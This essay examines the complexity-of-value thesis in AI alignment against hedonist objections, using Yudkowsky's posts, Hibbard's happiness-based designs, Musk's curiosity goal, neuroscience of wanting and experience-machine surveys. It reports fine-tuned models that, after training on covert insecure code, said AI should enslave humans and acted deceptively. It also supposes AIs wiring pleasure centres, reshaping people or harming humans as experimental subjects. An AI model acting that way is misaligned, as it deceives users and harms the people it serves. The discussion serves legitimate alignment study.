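# The simple-values objection to the complexity of value thesis

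## What the thesis says, and the older idea that happiness is all we value

The complexity of value thesis holds that no short rule captures what people value, so a powerful AI following any short rule would fail to produce a future people would want. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and its best-known defender is the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The simple-values objection is that human values, or at least the ones that matter, come down to a single principle, most often happiness.

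Suppose an AI capable of remaking the world is told to "maximize happiness". If happiness is all that matters, this goal might be sufficient. The AI might fill space with hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) and preserve nothing else, and that would be the best possible outcome, however odd it looked. But if people also care about truth, friendship, or running their own lives, an AI following this instruction would destroy nearly everything they care about.

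### What "complex" means here

Algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. A million sevens in a row have very low complexity, because one line of code prints them. A million rolls of a ten-sided die almost certainly have close to the highest complexity a million digits can have, because no program that prints them is much shorter than one that contains them all. The first million digits of pi look as patternless as the die rolls, yet a few lines of code generate them. So something can look complicated throughout and still follow from a short rule, and there is no general method for finding the shortest program. People who raise the simple-values objection are in effect betting that human values, like the digits of pi, look complicated but follow from a short rule.

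A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake, while an instrumental value, such as money, is something they value only for what it brings about. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a score, and an agent that has one tries to get the highest score it can. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent weights each outcome's score by the outcome's probability and picks the action with the highest total.

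A utility function outputs a single number, but that number can reflect many values. The rule that computes it may be one line long or a billion lines long. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that utility functions can express any preferences that are complete (they rank every pair of outcomes) and transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C).

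### The thesis and its parts

The fullest statement of the thesis is *Complexity of value*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. The thesis is that if an AI had to do the right thing without observing humans again or receiving any advice or further data after it was finished, its preferences would have to contain a large amount of information.

The complexity of value thesis goes further than the orthogonality thesis, which says that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. Orthogonality allows for a brilliant machine that wants only paperclips, but it leaves open whether goodness is easy to write down. If the right goal took hardly more code than "make diamonds", careful engineers could write it in. The complexity of value thesis denies that the right goal is that simple. Arbital contrasts values with finding out facts, which has a small core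 of preferring hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. Brains that evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes had enough of that core to discover general relativity. If values have no such core, an AI that does well on a varied set of moral problems may still fail on the next one.

Besides orthogonality, the thesis consists of three propositions. One of them, intrinsic complexity, is the claim that value consists of many independent facts, which no single simple rule generates. The article illustrates this with a programmer who tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and then a human in a perfect simulation. The programmer objects that relationships ought to be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good.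 The earlier answers never settle the next question. But the example assumes that the programmer is right to keep rejecting the proposals, and a committed hedonist might have accepted the brain with the wire.

Incompressibility is the claim that attempts to reduce these facts to one elegant principle fail, and that no simple instruction happens to produce good outcomes anyway. The argument for it is that there are far fewer short programs than long strings, so most long strings have no short program. Each ten bits of shortening cuts the share of strings that allow it about a thousandfold. (Arbital gives "fewer than 1 in 1024" for squeezing 1,000 bytes into 990, but that is the figure for saving ten bits; for ten bytes it is closer to one in 10<sup>24</sup>.) The arithmetic is fine, but it applies to strings picked at random. Evolution produced human values, and the digits of pi show that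 a simple process can produce complex-looking output. The article offers only a strong prior expectation, and grants that there is no central demonstration that every reduction must fail.

Fragility of value is the claim that omitting or changing a small part of our values can destroy most of the worth of a future optimized for the rest. An AI given 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of our values might produce none of the value rather than 95 percent of it, for instance because the missing bytes required somebody to be conscious and experience the good life. *Complexity of value*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosts much of Yudkowsky's writing, compares this to dialing a phone number, where getting nine of ten digits right does not reach a person 90 percent similar to your friend.

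The official truth condition is more qualified than the slogan. The thesis is true if, with viable and acceptable ways of developing AI, there is no reliably knowable way to write the AI's object-level preferences as a structure of low algorithmic complexity and still get enough of the possible value. So a simple principle that was true but impossible to confirm would not refute the thesis.

The words "object-level" exclude what Arbital calls "meta" solutions, such as "Do what humans would want on reflection." Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal of roughly that kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. The instruction is short because it refers to humans instead of spelling out what they value, just as "Copy every book in that library" is short however long the books are. Such a goal could succeed even if human values were enormously complex, so its brevity is no evidence that they are simple.

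The words "viable and acceptable" exclude an unusual case. A very small program might, in principle, pick out human values by re-running evolution, creating a hundred billion intelligent species and keeping one that resembled us. Strictly speaking, human values would then have low algorithmic complexity. Arbital sets this case aside because the computation is unrealistic and because creating and discarding all those minds would be a moral horror. That is reasonable for engineering purposes, but it means the working thesis is about short rules somebody could actually use, and the objector needs a rule of that kind.

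### Pleasure as the only master

The opposing view is much older than computers. Jeremy Bentham began *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) by placing mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure", which he said determine what we shall do and point out what we ought to do. Philosophers now distinguish these two claims. Psychological hedonism holds that people are ultimately motivated only by pleasure and the avoidance of pain. Ethical hedonism holds that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* finds both in Bentham's first two sentences. Either could be true without the other. For example, people might pursue many things for their own sake even if only pleasure were good in itself.

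A third idea in the same chapter is what people would accept after thinking. Bentham's principle of utility approves of actions as they tend to increase happiness, and he admitted that few people embraced it without reserve. So he wrote ten steps of self-questioning for the reluctant reader, who "may come to reconcile himself to it" at the end. He also thought that people who attack the principle draw their reasons from it without realizing it. He hardly separates what people would accept after thinking from what they want or what is right.

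Psychological hedonism already faced a serious objection. In 1729 Bishop Joseph Butler had observed that people desire esteem, knowledge and to be loved, and David Hume later added the desires for food, vengeance and the happiness of others. None of these desires has one's own pleasure as its object. The best hedonist reply is that they are not basic, because we have them only when we expect pleasure from them. On this account, a soldier who chooses a painful death to save his comrades does so for the half-second of pleasure he expects from feeling heroic. Hedonists can always give an explanation like this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is no reason to believe it, and someone else could just as well explain every motive as a wish for survival or self-improvement. Whether such desires are basic looks like a question for empirical psychology, though even designing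 a study that separates basic from non-basic motives would be a serious challenge.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described an experience machine that gives you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes on your brain. You choose the program in advance, and once inside you don't know that you are in the tank. Nozick thought we would not plug in for life, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not merely have the experience of it. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky later made a similar point about a pill that gives the joy of scientific discovery.

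A sincere refusal to enter the machine counts against the idea that we want only good experiences, unless it comes from fear of the tank or doubt that the machine works. Researchers have since run surveys to find out whether such worries explain people's refusals. A refusal counts against ethical hedonism only if our reluctance is a guide to what is good.

In 1973 the philosopher William Frankena drew up a list of things valuable in themselves, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* calls one of the most comprehensive anyone has suggested. It includes pleasure and happiness, but also life and health, knowledge, beauty, virtue, love and friendship, the just distribution of goods and evils, power, freedom, security, adventure, and a good reputation. Defenders of complexity rely heavily on this list. Its length alone proves little, since two dozen phrases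 are still a short description. It matters more whether each phrase has a short definition that separates its valuable forms from its worthless ones, and according to Arbital, many do not.

The encyclopedia presents the list as a list of intrinsic goods, whereas Arbital uses it as a list of what many cultures and people seem to value. A hedonist can agree that many people seem to value these things and still deny that all of them are intrinsic goods.

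### The question enters AI

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) based a design for AI on the old answer. He distrusted laws for robots because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine would find the loopholes, so he wanted machines whose basic emotion was love for all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more powerful ones as their source of reward.

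In the same column, Hibbard warns against using a single number such as average happiness, since a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) replaced immediate pleasure with long-term life satisfaction, gave priority to the least happy, and suggested counting the dead as maximally unhappy so that the machine would gain nothing by killing anyone. Each of these sensible changes makes the rule longer.

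In a chapter he circulated in 2006 and published in 2008, Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) protested by email that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than people do, and that tiny smileys would not fool it. Yudkowsky (2006) answered that the outcome is stupid only by the programmers' standard, and that the AI does not inspect its code and return it to them if the result isn't what they meant. Hibbard's later *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) still calls the objection contradictory, because it supposes an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face.

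Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* (2008) gives the fuller argument. Photographs labeled "smile" and "not a smile" are consistent with both a concept that includes tiny smiley faces made of molecules and one that excludes them. We exclude them because we don't want a galaxy full of them, so the boundary of the concept depends on our other values. Even a perfect concept of a smile would not help, because an AI that pursued smiles could wire human faces into permanent smiles and copy those.

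Hibbard was surely right that a superintelligence could tell smiley faces from happy people. Yudkowsky's point still holds that its reward might not depend on that difference. But the smiley faces are an example of failing to specify happiness, and a hedonist wouldn't value them any more than anyone else would.

Robin Lee Powell challenged happiness itself on the same mailing list, saying that the AI would find people's pleasure centers and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) replied that most people would not recognize this as long-term life satisfaction. Satisfied people, he wrote, are active, have love and meaningful work, and enjoy curious conversation. This answers Powell well but does little to support simple values, because Hibbard's account of happiness includes a fair part of Frankena's list.

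Hibbard later gave up the design. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that the AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy, and said that this made the smiley-face argument moot. By 2014 he held that no set of rules adequately describes human values and that machines should learn them statistically. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) recounts the dispute and adds that language models already learn human values from the text they train on. If so, engineers may not need to write the values down, but this doesn't settle whether a short rule underlies them.

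### Three forms of the objection

"Human values are simple" can mean three different things, and the evidence for one may be useless for another.

The descriptive form is that people in fact want only one thing. Its defenders have to show that a single basic desire lies behind every human motive, and being able to redescribe each motive in terms of that desire is not enough evidence, while one well-established exception is enough to refute the claim.

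According to the reflective form, people want many things now but would want only one in reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and particular judgments agree after full reflection. People's refusal to enter Nozick's experience machine today doesn't refute this, since the refusal might be a prejudice that they would lose after careful thought. A defender of this form must say what kind of reflection counts and show that it would lead people to drop their other values and end up with the same one. Bentham's ten steps are an early attempt at such a process, though he said only that "perhaps" it would work.

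The realist form is that only one thing is good in itself, whatever people want now or would want later. It depends on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone wants or believes. LessWrong concedes that the position is coherent, since perhaps only some of our values are morally relevant and those form a tractable subset. Showing that people want many things does not refute it. Its defenders need an argument that nothing else on Frankena's list is good in itself. If they want an AI to act on the view, they also need a reason for it to pursue the one good even when people who want the other things object.

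Whichever version of the objection they choose, objectors also need a short, usable definition of the one thing they say we value. Hedonists disagree about what pleasure is. Some think it is a felt quality of experience, and others think it is an attitude directed at an object. Diamond is easier to define, since it is just carbon atoms in a known lattice. Yet a commenter on the Arbital page observes that even if every human were certain of wanting only diamonds, we would not be ready to commit irrevocably to a particular specification.

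## 2007 to 2009: Yudkowsky's case against a single principle, and its later restatement

Yudkowsky made most of his case in blog posts between late 2007 and early 2009. He was writing partly for people who kept offering him one-line goals for a superintelligence. In *Fake Fake Utility Functions* (2007), he named happiness as one of the more common suggestions. Arbital later restated the case in terms of program length.

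### The pill

The futurist Greg Stock predicted that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky told him he wouldn't take them. Stock said the pills would be so much more fun that actual science couldn't compete, and Yudkowsky replied that in that case he would make sure never to take them. Stock seemed surprised by this answer, which surprised Yudkowsky.

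In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky argues that a hedonist has to show that happiness is the only consideration in every decision. Showing that it figures in most decisions, or even that it is the most important consideration in every decision, is not enough. He credits this point to a paper by Sober and Wilson. Much of what we do makes us happy, but a consequence of an action need not be the reason for it. Someone who takes an ibuprofen while writing a blog post is glad to lose the headache, and may also want to finish the post.

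This is the right standard for the descriptive form of the objection, because one real exception would refute it. The pill may be such an exception. Yudkowsky adds that he would refuse to live in a simulation even if he could take another pill to forget that it was one, so he can't be refusing to avoid the future misery of knowing. A hedonist can still say that the thought of a fake life is unpleasant to Yudkowsky while he is choosing. No pill can rule this out, because the choice always comes before the forgetting. But this reply is strained, because the hedonist must then explain why fakery would bother someone who cares only about pleasure.

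A more serious limitation is that Yudkowsky is reporting his own preferences. If he has many terminal values, "everyone wants only happiness" is false, but Stock might still want only happiness. The essay begins by asking whether we *should* care about things apart from the happiness they bring, but ends with a list of what Yudkowsky does care about: art, science, love, lust, freedom, friendship. An ethical hedonist can accept that he cares about these things and still hold that we should care about them only for the happiness they bring.

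Yudkowsky agrees with the hedonist that experience is necessary for value, but he denies that it is enough. He says he would not value a screensaver that drew beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever saw them, and that everything he can think of valuing involves people and their experiences somewhere. In his view, full value requires both a real discovery and a person who enjoys it.

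### Complexity and a mother's love

In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), Yudkowsky attacks the way people defend one-line goals. His example is an AI that maximizes complexity. When he pressed its supporters about a mother's love for her children, they answered that the AI would see how complicated the parent-child relationship is and so would encourage mothers to love their children.

Yudkowsky finds two faults in this. One is that the supporters stopped searching as soon as they reached an answer they liked. An AI that really maximized complexity would look for something more complex than a family and build that instead. Arbital applies the same reasoning to freedom. A little more freedom can make a person a little happier, so an AI with little influence on the world might promote freedom for the sake of happiness, but a powerful one would compare all its options and produce many brains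 set to maximum happiness.

The other fault is that the justification runs backward. People who valued only complexity would say that a mother's love matters because it increases complexity, and that they would stop valuing the relationship if it became simpler. Advocates of complexity instead recommend it because it leads to love, which suggests that they value love itself. Yudkowsky compares them to someone whose One Great Idea is bananas. That person will sell more bananas by arguing that they lead to better sex than by arguing that sex is good only when it leads to bananas.

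The complaint about backward justification is weaker than it looks, because people normally test general principles against particular judgments they already trust. A scientist who shows that a new theory predicts the tides isn't admitting to caring more about tides than about theories. Citing a mother's love in support of a principle is fair if the principle really implies it. The principle of maximizing complexity doesn't, so the fault that matters is the unfinished search.

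A consistent hedonist commits neither fault. She says that a mother's love is good only for the happiness it brings, and that it is acceptable to replace it with hedonium if hedonium brings more. Yudkowsky replies that people who go that far at least won't convince anyone else, which may be true but doesn't make them wrong.

### Elon Musk's curious AI

Elon Musk has proposed a goal of this kind since he launched his AI company xAI. Fortune (2023) reported that he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". His most recent version is in an October 2026 interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, published in Chinese translation in Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). In it, Musk says the most important principle for AI safety is to pursue factual truth as far as possible and to build in curiosity about everything in the universe. According to the article's summary, he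 expects such an AI to see human civilization as a valuable specimen of evolution and to watch people from a distance, as people watch chimpanzees in a nature reserve.

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Musk called his goal the best he could think of for producing "a great future for humanity". He openly values that future and offers curiosity as a means to it, not as the only thing people value. So the complaint about backward justification doesn't apply to him, but the one about the unfinished search does. Musk told Patel that an AI trying to understand the universe would keep humanity because humans are "more interesting than rocks". Patel replied that we are not as interesting as what the AI could turn us into. Musk said that eliminating humanity would gain the AI only a tiny number of extra, identical robots and would lose all the information associated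 with us. But as Patel pointed out, the AI could make a million different varieties of robot.

The blogger Scott Alexander had answered Musk's 2023 version in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he wrote, and their curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might make half of humanity flourish and keep the other half suffering as a control group, or scan everyone and run simulations that use few resources. Under some formal definitions of curiosity, it might prefer random noise to people, because noise is more complex. The nature reserve example also gives Musk's argument little support. People have kept chimpanzees in laboratories out of curiosity, and they set up reserves largely because they care about the animals.

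The problem with truth-seeking is instead that it is useful for nearly every goal. Patel mentioned the Soviet and Nazi physicists who made real discoveries, and an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would also need accurate beliefs.

Musk also told Patel that the AI should maximize the scope and scale of consciousness, including the number of types of consciousness. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Musk doesn't seem so concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. If that is right, Musk values this goal for itself, but it gives humans little protection.

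### Futures that lack one thing

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky turns from bad principles to nearly perfect ones. He imagines a mind with almost every human value except boredom, which replays a single highly optimized experience until the end of time. Another mind pursues the feelings people enjoy most but not the things those feelings are about, so it feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend when it has done none of these. Finally, he imagines an optimizer without consciousness that makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. He admits he doesn't quite know whether this last case is possible.

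A hedonist agrees that the future without consciousness is worthless, but she sees nothing wrong with the other two if the pleasure is as great as it could be. So the examples of boredom and empty feelings persuade readers who already value variety and reality. That is probably most readers, which is some evidence against the descriptive form but very little against the realist one.

Fragility is also not evidence of complexity. "Conscious pleasure" is a two-word value, but if you delete "conscious", a hedonist may lose everything she cares about. A ten-digit phone number is also short, and one wrong digit makes it useless. Complexity gives a designer more places to make a mistake, while fragility increases the damage from each mistake. The damage also depends on how hard something is optimizing for the values that remain, and on whether anybody can still correct it. For example, a town council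 that forgot about variety would hear complaints and could change course.

Yudkowsky argues that trying to repair the rule by asking for "varied, real, conscious happiness" relies on short English words that have a lot of hidden detail. "Varied," for instance, leaves open how different an experience must be before it stops counting as the same one again.

He also considers whether every advanced mind would be capable of boredom, since boredom evolved in us because it was useful. Any agent has to divide its time between exploring new options and exploiting the best one it has found. He argues that most possible agents would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat the best option indefinitely. Humans want steady novelty for its own sake, which he thinks is an accident of how we evolved.

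### Why human motives are many

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky explains how a single criterion could have produced many motives. Natural selection favors genes by inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies a gene leaves, including copies in relatives. It could in principle have produced creatures that wanted only fitness, but humans are obviously not like this. Such creatures would eat because they knew food was necessary for reproduction, have no interest in sex with contraception, and give up sweets once sweets became harmful.

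One reason is that nobody had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century, and an animal that tried to maximize it without knowing much biology would have failed. Another is the order in which things evolved. Long before any animal could plan far ahead, brains were learning from rewards, which came from events that had tended to accompany reproduction. An animal that can't foresee that eating fat will help it survive the winter can still eat fat because it tastes good. When our ancestors became able to plan, they used planning to pursue the rewards that already existed, because this took a much smaller change than rebuilding the brain around fitness. Yudkowsky calls the resulting desires "a thousand shards of desire", and they include a mother's love for her daughter, which she feels without working out what it is for.

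Yudkowsky's evolutionary account is the best evidence in the early essays, because it gives a reason to expect many motives without relying on anyone's reaction to a thought experiment. It also refutes a rival simple theory, that people are really trying to spread their genes. But it is less damaging to hedonism. A hedonist can accept the whole account and say that evolution gave us many sources of one reward, and that the reward is what we want. The account explains what triggers the reward, but it doesn't establish whether we want the triggers themselves or whether people would keep all these motives after reflection.

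### Counting programs

Arbital's argument that values are incompressible starts from the fact that most strings can't be compressed much. Suppose a complete specification of value takes 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. There are 2<sup>8000</sup> strings of that length, and programs of 990 bytes or less could produce at most about one in 2<sup>80</sup> of them.

Such a program has at most 7,920 bits. There is one program of length zero, two of length one, four of length two, and so on, so the total is

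1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2<sup>7920</sup> = 2<sup>7921</sup> − 1.

Each program produces at most one string. The share of 1,000-byte strings that compress to 990 bytes is therefore less than 2<sup>7921</sup> / 2<sup>8000</sup>, or one in 2<sup>79</sup> (about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup>). For a ten-byte rule, which is closer to what the objector has in mind, the share is below one in 2<sup>7919</sup>. The result holds for any programming language, as long as nobody chooses the language after seeing the string.

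These numbers apply only to strings picked at random, however overwhelming they look. We can't use them to determine whether human values are more like die rolls or like the digits of pi.

In 2011, a LessWrong contributor defended the presumption of complexity by arguing that very few possible values are simple, and that a person could have one of them only if their brain were cleanly designed around that goal. Human brains are full of accidental detail, and he thought that expecting all of it to amount to a simple summary was like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner on a regular grid. He concluded that anyone who believes in simple values needs strong evidence. Another contributor asked why simplicity should be rare, since much of mathematics is simple, and said that someone has to show that minds are different.

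The challenge seems fair. Physicists can say that the air won't gather in the corner because they know how molecules move, but there is no comparable theory of how brains give rise to values. The best substitute is evolutionary history, which does support the view that values are accidental and detailed. But then the argument rests on that history, and the counting adds little.

The defender's second argument is stronger. If our values are simple but we don't know which simple rule is correct, then our knowledge of them is still complicated, and that knowledge is all we can give an AI. This is a good reason not to hard-code a guess today. The reply was that if a simple answer exists, people might find it within a few decades and hard-code it then.

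Arbital also argues from past failures to reduce all human value to one principle, including Bentham's attempt and that of the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who tried to reduce it to better compression of sensory information. This is a reasonable inductive argument, although a hedonist won't agree that Bentham failed.

### Whether goodness has a core

Arbital claims that value has no simple core, so an AI that behaves well on some moral problems may not behave well on others. This claim is partly testable. Arbital also advises suspicion of an AI that seems to get moral answers right for no apparent reason, since it has more likely learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it.

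In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a result that seems to point the other way. They fine-tuned language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write insecure code without telling the user. Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialized set of examples. When asked about unrelated subjects, the models sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. Training on secure code had no such effect, nor did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Most of the other researchers they surveyed before publishing found the results highly surprising.

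The effect seems to depend on something the models had already learned. Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, notes that the effect appears even in models never trained on human preferences. Soligo (2025) compared models fine-tuned on insecure code, bad medical advice and extreme sports. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and a "direction" is a pattern of change in that list. All three models had learned nearly the same direction, and removing it made misaligned models behave well again, including models trained on different data. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment was uneven across questions, and that they could predict a model's scores on particular questions from its internal state before the narrow fine-tuning.

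Yudkowsky said he would not have predicted the original result, and called it possibly "the best AI news of 2025 so far". In comments that Mowshowitz collected in *On Emergent Misalignment*, he takes it as a sign that all good things are getting tangled together in the model as "a central preference vector", so that training the model to write bad code makes it worse in general. He expects this to let people get more use out of AI before it becomes dangerous, but he does not expect it to last. He compares current models to someone who has memorized a million routes through a town, and a superintelligence to someone with a map, whose preferences would be clearly separated from its knowledge.

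The result is real evidence against the practical prediction that moral training won't generalize, though most of the evidence is about bad conduct spreading, and good conduct might spread less easily. It is much weaker evidence that value is simple. Qureshi's summary of an interview with Evans describes models inferring a broad character from narrow examples, using what they learned from their original training text. Human writing includes a lot about what else a person who secretly sabotages your code might do. A model could learn these associations whether or not a single rule explains them.

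Nor does a short direction inside a network amount to a short definition. Write K(x) for the length of the shortest program that produces x. If a pointer p picks out a concept of value V inside a network N, then, ignoring a small constant,

K(V) ≤ K(N) + K(p).

One of the models Betley and colleagues used has about 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they take up 64 gigabytes, while a direction in the model takes up roughly ten kilobytes. The direction is short because it refers to the network, just as "Copy every book in that library" is short because it refers to the books. But the size of the network doesn't show that value is complex either. The formula gives only an upper limit, and most of the 64 gigabytes have to do with other things, such as French grammar and how to write code.

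Engineers may not need to know which it is. Arbital says that writing out "worthwhile happiness" by hand would be at least as hard as writing a formal rule for recognizing pictures of cats, which it calls impossible. Trained networks now recognize cats without anyone having written that rule. If engineers could similarly point an AI at a learned concept of goodness, they wouldn't need a short definition. They would still have to check that the concept stayed accurate when a powerful system optimized for it, a test Yudkowsky expected Hibbard's smile detector to fail.

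## 2010 to 2012: evidence from brain science, and whether reflection would simplify our values

Yudkowsky had argued mainly from his own preferences and from evolution. Luke Muehlhauser (2011) added laboratory evidence in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, also published on LessWrong. He describes a two-step argument he uses with people who think that pleasure motivates everything we do, or that a superintelligence should simply maximize pleasure.

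Muehlhauser first asks people to imagine that scientists can connect their brains to a machine that gives them the greatest possible pleasure for the rest of a very long life. The scientists would then launch them into deep space, where nobody could interfere. Most people tell him they would refuse. They like pleasure, but they also want to visit Costa Rica and help the people they love succeed. Muehlhauser grants that people can be wrong about their own desires, so he then cites experiments in which wanting something and enjoying it occur separately.

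### Wanting without liking

Rats can't report whether they are enjoying something, so researchers judge it from their facial reactions. Rats and human infants both lick their lips when they taste sugar water, and gape when they taste something bitter. These reactions reflect pleasure and not just taste. Very salty water normally makes a rat gape, but a rat that is short of salt licks its lips at it, and people who are short of salt say it tastes good. Researchers can measure wanting separately, for example by how hard an animal works for a reward.

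In one experiment, mice with raised levels of dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, worked harder for sweet food and were less easily distracted than ordinary mice, but showed no more signs of enjoying the food when they got it. In another, researchers gave rats intense doses of salt when the rats were short of it for the first time. The rats had never enjoyed salt that strong, but their brains showed activity associated with wanting it. A hedonist might answer that rats are born expecting salt to be pleasant when they need it, and that the mice expected more pleasure than they got.

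That answer doesn't fit some of the evidence from people. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed in 1993 that addictive drugs can make the brain's dopamine system oversensitive, so that people want a drug more and more without liking it more. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes a study in which cocaine users could press either of two buttons. On one day, one button gave saline and the other a dose of cocaine too weak to produce any feeling or any detectable effect on the heart. The users said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had pressed them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

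Removing dopamine has the reverse effect. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of it in two brain regions never ate or drank voluntarily, but they reacted normally when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, give milkshakes normal ratings even when they are apathetic about getting them.

The distinction between wanting and liking has held up well since 2011. Robinson and Berridge, who are defending their own theory, complain that some prominent addiction researchers still write as if dopamine caused pleasure. But other researchers use the distinction too. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, a recent review, attributes wanting and liking to overlapping but distinct brain circuits. In *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals*, a brain-imaging study, one region responded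 most to cues that predicted juice and another to the juice itself. The researchers call this consistent with the distinction but not proof of it, since they didn't ask people how much they enjoyed the juice.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* partly disagrees. It argues that wanting normally depends on how rewarding a thing is, and that when the two separate, it is often only because a drug, an experimenter or an illness has interfered with dopamine. If that is right, psychological hedonism might still be roughly true of ordinary motives. But psychological hedonism is a claim about every human motive, so the motives of people with addictions still count against it.

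The experiments give less support to the complexity of value thesis. "Wanting" in this research means a pull toward a reward, often set off by a cue and sometimes unconscious. An addict can feel it toward a drug that he sincerely wishes to give up, and he wouldn't list that pull among the things he values for their own sake. So the experiments are good evidence that something besides pleasure moves us, but they don't show whether truth or friendship does. One commenter on Muehlhauser's essay predicted that people would just replace "maximize pleasure" with "maximize neural correlates of wanting". Another said that a proper pleasure machine would stimulate wanting and learning as well as liking.

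### Do people really refuse the machine?

Muehlhauser gave no figures for how many people turn down his machine. Philosophers have since surveyed people about Nozick's original machine, which simulates a whole life and not just bliss. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students (84 percent) preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 71 percent preferred reality when they read a shorter version.

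In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's thought experiment. He asked students to imagine learning that their present life was a simulation, and to choose between staying in it and returning to reality. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 percent chose to return when told nothing about their real life, 50 percent when told they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 13 percent when told they were really in a maximum-security prison. De Brigard concluded that people prefer the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call an unjustified preference for things as they are status quo bias. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still thinks that this bias and a dislike of risk may explain why people refuse Nozick's machine, and notes that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning in them.

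These were small surveys. Only 24 students answered the prison version, so the 13 percent were three people. Smith objected in 2011 that De Brigard's scenarios treat relationships differently from Nozick's. Students might have thought that leaving the simulation meant losing everyone they knew. Smith's experiments suggest that this makes status quo bias look stronger than it is, though Weijers thinks some bias would remain.

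Weijers tried to avoid the problem by asking what would be best for a stranger called Boris. In his 2011 surveys, 48 percent of students (45 of 93) thought Boris should connect to the machine, far more than the 16 percent who would connect themselves, although the surveys differed in other ways. When Weijers rewrote the story to remove the pull of the status quo, the figure was 60 percent (75 of 124). The difference between the two Boris scenarios fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. He concludes that his least biased scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter to well-being.

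Some people also don't accept the terms of the thought experiment. In Weijers's survey, 34 percent of those who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that conflict with the story, such as worries that the machine might break down or not work as described. Without these answers, about 44 refusals and 13 acceptances remain, so 77 percent still refused. Philosophers may be no better at accepting the terms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2018 study by Löhr that found failures of imagination in 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 percent of the laypeople.

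Status quo bias weakens the evidence that people value reality, but it does little to show that they want only pleasure. A student who gives up a millionaire's life in Monaco because she is used to her own probably isn't choosing the most pleasant life available, and the three students who chose prison certainly aren't. According to the encyclopedia, distress at the thought of plugging in may explain some refusals, but to explain all of them, psychological hedonists have to assume, without proof, that people have unconscious desires.

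The surveys are more useful for defending ethical hedonism. The usual argument against it is that many people care about contact with reality, and the best explanation is that such contact is good for them. If a bias explains their answers equally well, this argument is much weaker.

### The Golem Genie

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) ask what would happen if a very powerful machine put a moral theory into practice. They imagine an unstoppable genie that says it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone states to it. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that follows orders exactly.

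The genie is dangerous because of two properties, superpower and literalness. Superpower lets it reshape the world by efficient methods nobody expected. Literalness means it follows only the precise wording of a rule, without the common sense people would use to interpret it. Muehlhauser and Helm think a superintelligent AI would be dangerous for the same reasons.

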